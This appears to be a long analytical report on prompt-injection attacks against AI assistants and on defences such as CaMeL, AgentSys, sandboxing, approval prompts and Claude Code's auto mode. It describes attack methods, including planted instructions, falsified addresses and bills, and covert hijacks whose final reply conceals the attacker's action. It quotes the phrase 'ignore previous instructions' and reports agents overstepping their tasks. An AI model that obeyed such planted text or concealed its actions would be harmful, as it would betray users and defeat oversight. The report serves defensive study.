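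The gap between Anthropic and its rivals is large enough to take seriously, but Anthropic chose which results to publish, and outsiders can't easily check such tests. Zhao and colleagues say that another well-known benchmark, built from 1.8 million attempts in a public competition, stays mostly private so that developers can't tune their models to it. This avoids the problem with AgentDojo, whose attacks are familiar, but everyone else has to trust the organisers. Wider participation helps somewhat. Staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues' (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection.

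Figures from different tests are much harder to compare, even for one company's models. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks or the tasks may have become harder, so the coding results don't show that the newer model is weaker.

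Success rates can also be hard to compare even when the number of attempts is the same. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all individual attacks succeeded. Gray Swan's figure of 63% for the same model is the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The 1.4% was also measured with Anthropic's newer safeguards in place. The rate was 8.0% without any safeguards and 7.6% with an older set, so in this test the new safeguards made far more difference than the old ones had.

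The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model in a browser succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. As with the outside test of Claude Code, this result doesn't show how the model would fare against other kinds of attack. Even for similar attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

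### Planted instructions on the open web

Laboratory tests can't show how often people meet these attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for them in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude pages that only discussed prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000, and those pages belonged to just 285 sites.

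Site owners had planted about 80% of these instructions themselves, and most were not trying to steal from anyone. The researchers collected 15,387 examples in total, including some from two other sources. Some examples had more than one purpose. More than half could disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce random numbers or other nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal details or copyrighted text. About 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, for instance by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. About 1,500 promoted a product, a web page or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts.

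Most of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Around half were in HTTP headers, information that a website sends before the page itself and that a browser doesn't display. Many others were in page code, or in text too small or faint to read.

Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages with planted instructions, in 5,200 trials, and the instructions rarely worked. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When models received the page with its structure intact, which helps them distinguish a hidden comment from the main article, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

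This is fairly reassuring for people who use an assistant to read public websites. They are currently more likely to get a bad summary than to lose data. But the search could find only instructions that used familiar phrases, the kind that current models resist best. An order disguised as a company procedure would have evaded both the search and some of the filters described above.

The archive also contains no private mailboxes, and a count of pages is a poor measure of targeted attacks. The person who hijacked Cline's build system in February 2026 used a single GitHub issue written for one particular agent.

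## Limits enforced outside the model

The agent that let an attacker into Cline's build system only needed permission to read and label bug reports. If it had had no other permissions, the planted text could have caused little more than wrong labels. Developers of any assistant can assume that someone will eventually fool the model and use ordinary software to limit the damage. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

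An attacker can't get past limits enforced outside the model just by rewording an email. The limits also apply when an assistant oversteps without an attacker's involvement. However, they can block the user's own tasks as well as the attacker's.

### Basic limits

Most limits outside the model apply after planted text has misled it, when the assistant tries to open private data, send something out or change something.

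| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Use of tools and data that the task doesn't need | Misuse of the tools and data it does need |
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting or paying through that account | Reading private data and leaking it another way, such as in a picture's address |
| Short-lived access tokens | Use of a stolen token after it expires | Anything done before then, or with a stolen key that renews tokens |
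| List of approved recipients | Messages to the attacker's address | Harmful messages to people on the list, and leaks that don't use messages |
| Sandbox | Access by code to files and keys outside it | Misuse of anything inside it, and of tools the assistant can still call |
| Blocked outgoing traffic | Direct transfers to the attacker's server | Transfers through an approved service that fetches outside addresses |

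For the invoice request, least privilege would mean permission to read mail and create calendar events, but not to send mail or delete anything. Gmail's permissions can't restrict an assistant to certain messages, but a developer can put a small program between Gmail and the assistant. The program holds the access token and can, for example, pass on only recent messages or leave out any that contain login codes.

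A developer can also choose a new set of tools for each task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes Tool Filter, a defence in which a model picks the smallest set of tools for the user's request before the agent starts work. When Wen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 8%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 64% to 62%. Tool Filter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as the payment tool when the user has asked to pay a bill.

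A list of approved recipients would stop an assistant from forwarding the user's inbox to a stranger. But a list drawn from the user's contacts would not have stopped ChatGPT Atlas from sending all of those contacts a phishing message on WhatsApp.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule for deciding which powers an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

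- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

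Meta's example is an email assistant with all three properties. A spam message contains instructions to collect private mail and send it to the attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without real private data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before it is sent. Restricting C is the most practical choice here, because an email assistant without private mail is of little use.

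The rule can also guide the design of other products. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself. This would block many attempts to hide private data in an address. A research agent could browse freely in a sandbox where the user isn't signed in to anything.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's third property also covers harmful actions. He also objected, there and in a forum post (simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", even though an agent can do harm without access to private data. For instance, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public web page could be tricked into posting a fraudulent link there. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious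 consequences of prompt injection, which is easier to defend than calling the combination safe.

Another problem with counting properties by session is that an instruction planted in an assistant's memory, as in the CoSnitch attack, can take effect in a later session. The rule covers this only if the developer also treats saved notes as untrustworthy input.

Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Meta's own agent Muse, launched less than a year later, also works in the background.

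### How CaMeL works

A general email assistant needs all three of Meta's properties. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that lets an assistant have all three but controls how data moves between its parts.

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed pairing a model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text with one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line and checks each tool call.

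Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using a request from the CaMeL paper. The user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The first model, the planner, sees this request but not the notes. It writes a program roughly like this:

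```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_reader("document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source.
2. It gives the notes to the second model, the reader, which finds Bob's address and the document's name. The reader can only return values, and the address has to be in the form of an email address.
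3. It labels both values as derived from the notes.
4. It fetches the document and labels it with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, it checks a policy. If the address is trusted and its owner may read the document, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

Computer scientists call this technique information-flow control. The labels stay with the data, so if the program makes a new value from the address, the interpreter should label that value as derived from the notes too. The planner never receives retrieved values, so text in the notes can't make it add a step.

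This separation can also improve privacy. The company that runs the planner doesn't receive the notes or the document, and the reader could be a smaller model on the user's own computer.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it misses

An attacker who can edit the meeting notes could try to misuse the request in several ways:

| Change to the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adds an order to forward the user's inbox | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the reader has no tools |
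| Replaces Bob's address with the attacker's | The interpreter stops the email or asks the user, because the address came from the notes and isn't on the trusted list |
| Replaces the document's name with that of an outdated price list | Bob receives the wrong document, because his address is trusted and he may read both documents |

Willison's original design would not have stopped the false address, because the planner would have passed it on without seeing it. CaMeL's check catches it, but if Bob is a new client, his real address also comes only from the notes, so it also fails the check. The user then has to decide which address to trust.

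The false document name gets through because the user asked the assistant to take it from the notes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, discuss a similar case in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill described in a file, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a false bill. Debenedetti and colleagues treat this as outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. A policy could forbid payments based on files, but it would block genuine bills too. Blocking only the false ones requires judging whether a bill is plausible, which can't be done from a label showing where it came from.

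Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable can reveal this without having a "secret" label. An outsider would struggle to exploit this gap, because the planner writes the program from the user's request. Another gap is that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer piece of text, which programs do routinely.

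Developers can fix individual gaps, but it is hard to show that none remain. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, a popular language that most models write well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's flexibility makes it difficult to analyse how data moves through a program, and recommends a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one and proved mathematically that its labels limit the flow of data, though their proof depends on developers labelling sources correctly.

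### What CaMeL costs

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that an assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for one with no defence. Wen and colleagues measured a much larger loss with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 31% to zero, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 64% to 30%. A stronger model would probably lose less, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model and the planner has to write a working program before seeing any of the data.

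Garby and colleagues tested stronger models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 71% with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with each model. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large. TypeGuard, another system with similar policies, also had a drop, from 15 to eight of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Some tasks require the assistant to act on details from an untrusted source. In a real product, the user could approve some of the blocked actions.

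Every attack failed in the runs that finished with the checks on, and only five of 622 attacks succeeded with them off. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from planning before reading. The checks halved the number of completed tasks and stopped very few additional attacks. Developers may still need them, because AgentDojo's standard attacks weren't designed to beat CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on changing addresses and amounts, which planning alone doesn't protect.

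In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could turn any instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave the file's author the control CaMeL was supposed to withhold.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planner mark a particular piece of outside data as acceptable. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both involved a false bill of the kind described above, because the exception that lets a user pay a genuine bill also lets a false one through.

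CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the time spent writing programs, rewriting them after errors and calling the reader. In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL used more than seven times as many tokens as an assistant with no defence.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A company might employ specialists to do this, but Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. After two decades in application security, he still finds such rules difficult.

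### AgentSys

AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues published in February 2026, also keeps untrusted text away from the main agent but lets it change its plan mid-task. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's result and returns only those items, so the full text never enters the main agent's context. The worker doesn't receive the user's request or the earlier conversation.

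A worker may call further tools. If a call could change something, such as by sending a message, another model compares it with the user's request and the list of previous calls. This checker isn't given the untrusted text. If it refuses the call, AgentSys removes from the text anything that looks like an instruction and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed number of times.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with several other designs on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent checks tool calls against rules based on the user's request. DRIFT makes a plan in advance but lets a model approve changes to it.

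| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

AgentSys completed slightly more tasks than the undefended assistant, perhaps because models follow a request better when the context is shorter. Attacks succeeded only 2.2% of the time even without the checker and the text cleaning, so most of the protection came from isolating the workers. When the attacks adapted to the defence, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on the banking tasks. These are good results, but they come from the system's own designers.

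AgentSys doesn't offer CaMeL's guarantees. A stranger may have written the name that a worker returns, and it could contain an instruction. False data is a bigger problem. In the request about Bob, a worker could read the altered notes and return the attacker's email address as the one the main agent had asked for. The main agent would then send the document there, and the checker wouldn't examine that call because it checks only the workers' calls. AgentSys gains some of its flexibility by omitting the check that stops this attack in CaMeL.

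### Chrome's separation of sites

Google uses a simpler form of separation in Chrome's Gemini agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites for each task, one that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type.

Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a basket at an online shop. The recipe site is on the list of sites the agent may read, and the shop is on the list of sites where it may act. A comment planted under the recipe could direct the agent to the user's bank, but the bank is on neither list. The design also keeps embedded content from unlisted sites, such as advertisements, from reaching the model. A further check allows the model to write only web addresses that are known to be public, to keep it from putting private data in them.

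Software enforces the lists, but a separate model judges whether a new site is relevant to the task. That model doesn't receive the web pages, so text planted in them can't reach it directly, but the model can still make mistakes.

The first version was less strict than the full design because it tracked only the sites where the agent could act. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with AI assistants in early 2026 and found that Chrome with Gemini still had the access an attacker would need to move data from one site to another if a prompt injection succeeded. The paper demonstrated the whole attack only on ChatGPT Atlas. A malicious page embedded part of another site, and when the user asked for a summary, Atlas typed the other site's content into a form that went to the attacker. This works only if the other site allows pages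 to embed it.

Even the full design would do little for someone who reads email in the browser. A stranger's message and the user's private mail are on the same site, so a list of sites can't keep them apart. Chrome tries to ask the user before the agent sends a message, which would help if the user noticed something wrong.

Chrome's design requires less setup than CaMeL's because users don't have to write policies. Parker doesn't say how many tasks the system completes or how much it delays them, but says that Google will adjust it to reduce unnecessary friction.

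### Open-ended requests

Limits work best when the user's request makes clear what the assistant should do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 43% of cases where the request gave every detail, such as a new address to enter. It succeeded in 64% of cases where the request named the action but left details to outside text, such as a bill in a file, and in 88% of the most open-ended cases, where the user asked the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

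Progent, DRIFT and a newer system called ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds of request. But when the request was open-ended, Progent and DRIFT often did this by giving the agent read-only access, which blocked the attacker's action but also prevented the agent from carrying out the user's to-do list.

AgentDojo has few such tasks, so it can make these defences look cheaper than they are. Ma and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life:

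| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 25.0% |

Progent had barely reduced the assistant's usefulness in Wen and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, but in this test it made the assistant nearly useless. ROPE did much better by tracking where sensitive details came from, and adaptive attacks on it succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, the assistant still completed about a third fewer tasks on Gemini with ROPE. Ma and three co-authors of the test also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

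Some researchers accept this loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper in which 11 researchers recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction is reasonable for a tool that only files invoices. But the companies selling general-purpose assistants advertise them for arbitrary tasks, many of which require an action that no fixed rule can safely approve in advance.

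## Asking the user to approve actions

When developers can't write a fixed rule for whether an action is safe, they usually leave the decision to the user, as CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two do in some cases. The user knows best what they wanted, but an assistant may ask for approval dozens of times a day, usually while the user is busy with something else.

### Before, during and after a task

Users consent once, when they connect an account, for example on Google's permission screen. That consent then covers everything the assistant does within the permissions granted. Many people are unwilling to give such broad consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58.9% of the software practitioners surveyed said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

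Users can also approve individual actions while the assistant works. This is more precise, but each prompt interrupts them, so many products offer an "Always allow" button, which applies one approval to later actions too.

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes avoids interrupting the user, but it is too late to prevent irreversible actions. About half of the practitioners in the survey do this, and 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent while it is running.

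### What an approval needs

An approval protects the user only if it meets four conditions:

1. The user sees the action that the software will actually carry out.
2. The user understands what the action will do.
3. The user has time to refuse before it happens.
4. Software enforces the refusal.

The Google permission screen meets the last two, because Google issues no access token until the user agrees. It is weaker on the first two, because it can name a permission to read mail but can't show what the assistant will later do with it. The user also may not realise that the permission covers emailed login codes.

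A prompt to run a shell command often fails the second condition. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code is in the file. Of the 290 incident reports it examines, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval. A programmer could read the file first, but that would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

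Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to Bob, and planted text replaces Bob's address with the attacker's. An approval prompt that shows only the name "Bob" hides the change, and one that shows the full address helps only if the user knows the correct one. Even a user who checks the address isn't protected from a malicious connector like postmark-mcp, which added a hidden recipient after the point of approval. Only the mail service handles the final list of recipients, so a prompt from the mail service would be more reliable than one from the assistant.

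The third condition was not met when Manus ran the program inside a malicious email and only then warned its user about the email. The fourth was not met when Summer Yue gave an instruction that no software enforced. By contrast, NewCore's gateway held back Grok Bot's requests no matter how often the bot tried.

### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The blog gu-log (2026) called security review at a 93% approval rate "theater". But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though they may do so because a plan is unsuitable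 rather than dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition within a session therefore makes people less careful, but it can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% approved the dangerous command even near the start. The testers may have been used to approving commands in their everyday work, and may have cared less because the project wasn't their own. Anthropic published the result to support making automatic approval the default, a change it also had commercial reasons to want.

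The habits programmers report are only somewhat better. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" just to dismiss them.

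*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described every action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. They probably agreed with some of these actions, since 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% also let it permanently delete an old timesheet, which was not part of the task.

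For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants saw fewer prompts but were no stricter, and approved those seven 46% of the time. The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether fewer prompts would help over a working day.

A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. That percentage leaves out people who had chosen "never", but that doesn't fully explain the difference between the groups. At least 19 of the 35 people in this group approved a $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 11 of 34 in the first group. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

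Sandboxing can remove many prompts without leaving each decision to a model or a rule. Commands run freely inside the sandbox, and the user gets a prompt only if the agent tries to reach something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (20 October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic doesn't report whether its staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

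Users also turn off approval prompts themselves. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

### Automatic approval

In an automatic-approval mode, a model decides in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode immediately allows certain safe actions, such as reading files and editing those in the project folder. A classifier checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text planted in the results can't reach it directly and the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

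The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check on any action the first one flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
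| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, in 1,000 simulated attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

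In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. But it missed 81% of dangerous actions in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of those actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Auto mode seems good at stopping obviously dangerous commands, but much less reliable when the right decision depends on what the user meant.

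Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode prevented the harm.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, called Auto-review. In the Anthropic-commissioned test that found a 0.00% attack success rate for Claude Code, Auto-review cut the success rate of prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Claude Code's result is weaker evidence about the effect of auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it.

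Anthropic says auto mode is better than having no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. It recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the final reply hides a hijack

Many users review an assistant's work by reading its final reply. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often that reply would alert users to a successful prompt injection. They ran 949 AgentDojo cases on each of four models and called a successful attack "covert" if the final reply gave no sign of it. GPT-4o judged the replies. In a sample of 500, it labelled 198 attacks as covert, and human reviewers labelled 201 as covert.

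The assistant's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. If it carries out the attacker's instruction and stops, it usually mentions that action, but if it then goes back to the user's task, it usually reports only on the task. Lee and colleagues designed planted text that exploits this by telling the assistant to return to the user's request after the attack.

| Model, with no added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded covertly | Share of successes that were covert |
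|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 36% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 38% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 24% | 73% |

AgentDojo's standard fake message from the user, which also sends the assistant back to its task, was already covert in 50–83% of its successes. The new text produced more covert attacks on all four models. On three of them, this was because it succeeded more often overall. On Llama, a larger share of its successes was also covert.

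Task Shield, a defence that compares each tool call with the user's request, cut the attack success rate on Qwen from 55% to 11%. The attacks that still succeeded were no easier to notice, and 96% of them were covert.

The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't show how often attacks on current assistants would succeed. Users might also notice that something was wrong, because Qwen completed only 35% of their tasks under attack, compared with 90% normally. Many products also display the assistant's tool calls, where an attentive user could spot the extra action. Someone who wants to know what an assistant has done should check its tool calls, the sent mail or the payment records. Asking for approval before an action is less vulnerable to this kind of concealment, because the request appears before the assistant writes its reply.

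### Asking only about rare, irreversible actions

A common answer to approval fatigue is to ask only about actions that are rare and hard to undo. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which supports the idea but is self-reported. The experiments are less encouraging: many testers approved a dangerous command near the start of a session, and a third of Yan's participants approved a permanent deletion when asked about every action. Neither experiment tested a prompt that appears once a week, which might get more attention.

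Approval prompts are worth having as a last check, but they shouldn't be the only protection. A user who has just asked an assistant to pay an invoice will expect a payment prompt, and may approve it even if an attacker has changed the bank details.

Yan's categories include spending, sending or publishing, and deleting, while Anthropic's classifier also has rules against weakening security. A workable list for a general assistant could combine these:

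- payments to a new recipient or above a set amount
- messages to people the user has never written to, and anything public
- permanent deletion, or deletion of many items at once
- changes to passwords, recovery addresses, forwarding rules or the assistant's own permissions
- sharing files or account access with someone new
- commands that change a live system or run outside the sandbox

Yan's other category is access to private information. An email assistant can't ask for approval each time it needs this access, because almost every task would trigger a prompt. Limiting which messages the assistant can open would work better. Some actions should have no approval button. For example, auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do this has to switch modes or run the command personally.

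Each prompt should show the full address or account number, the amount, and whether the user can undo the action. It should also show where the details came from, because a note such as "new account number, taken from an email received today" gives the user a reason to check. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a folder with one command may ask to use another.

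An "always allow" option can remain if what it permits is narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a system called ConLeash limited each lasting approval to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary "always allow" option permitted unrestricted use of the tool.

Software also has to recognise which actions need approval. Yan had a model sort tools by their descriptions and found that a rule against a category would have missed 14% of the tools in it. Developers can label tools by hand instead, but they would have to recheck the labels whenever a connector changed.

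## The pressure to relax safeguards for usefulness

Most of the safeguards described so far slow an assistant down, interrupt its user or stop it from finishing some tasks. Companies that sell assistants therefore have a reason to weaken them. The case for expecting them to do so runs as follows:

1. An assistant becomes more useful as it gains access to more accounts, reads more outside content and acts more freely.
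2. Safeguards cost completed tasks, time or clicks.
3. Makers and users notice these costs every day but rarely notice an attack.
4. A company that imposes fewer limits gains users from its rivals.

Companies will therefore loosen limits before anyone has shown that their assistants can withstand attacks. Product decisions since 2025 provide evidence both for and against these claims about how people and markets behave.

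### How much access a task needs

Meredith Whittaker is president of the foundation behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. In a July 2025 speech covered in Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025), she listed what an agent needs to book a restaurant. It has to see the user's calendar to find a free evening, use the browser to find a restaurant, pay with the user's credit card, and reach friends through the contacts list and messaging apps. HeadTopics reports a similar point from Ori Lahav, who developed the ChatMate attack. He says the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta both make AI useful and create the risk, and that all three are growing.

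The agent could make the booking with less access. It needs to know which evenings are free, make one payment and send a few messages, all of which it could do without seeing the user's other appointments or reading years of conversation. Products often request much more because phones and online services offer few narrow permissions. An assistant needs some private data to be useful, but that doesn't explain why Muse could read every notification on an Android phone by default.

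The companies that control the platforms can change this. Paul reports that in November 2026 Apple sharply restricted the Mac accessibility tools that Muse had used to read Signal messages, and added permissions specifically for agents. Google said it was considering changes.

### Safeguards that cost little

In the tests described earlier, the share of completed tasks lost to a defence ranged from almost none for Tool Filter to about half for CaMeL on a small model. Most safeguards make a product somewhat less useful, but there are exceptions. Sandboxing removed most of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's internal use, and AgentSys did not reduce the number of completed tasks in its designers' test. Designs like these can make a product both safer and less intrusive, although neither of these two stops every attack.

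Inconvenience to users also can't explain every missing safeguard. Anthropic released eight versions of Claude for Chrome without a one-line check against forged clicks, although the check would not have inconvenienced anyone who clicked for themselves. Similarly, xAI added an off switch for Grok Bot's background checks only after NewCore complained, although the switch would not have inconvenienced people who wanted the checks. These omissions look more like inattention to security than a sacrifice of security for usefulness. Competition may still have contributed, since a company rushing to release features has less time to fix flaws.

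### Normalization of deviance

Johann Rehberger, who found many of the attacks on coding agents, argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025) that companies and users grow careless because most risky decisions turn out fine. The title borrows a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA gradually came to accept the damage.

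Rehberger sees the same pattern with AI. A company knows that a model's output is unreliable and that attackers can influence it, but acts on it without checking because checking is slow. When nothing bad happens, the company takes this as evidence of safety and removes another check. Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw fits this pattern. Weeks of success with a test inbox gave her the confidence to connect her real one.

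A good record is some evidence of safety, but people infer too much from it. If an assistant has completed *n* similar, independent tasks without harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 safe tasks, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, someone who gives the assistant 20 tasks a day would suffer harm about once every 17 days.

A good record is even weaker evidence about attacks. An attacker may wait until a product has enough users to be worth the effort, and the victim of an attack like EchoLeak may never notice it. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy organisation Encode believes many more incidents occur than companies disclose, though he doesn't give a number.

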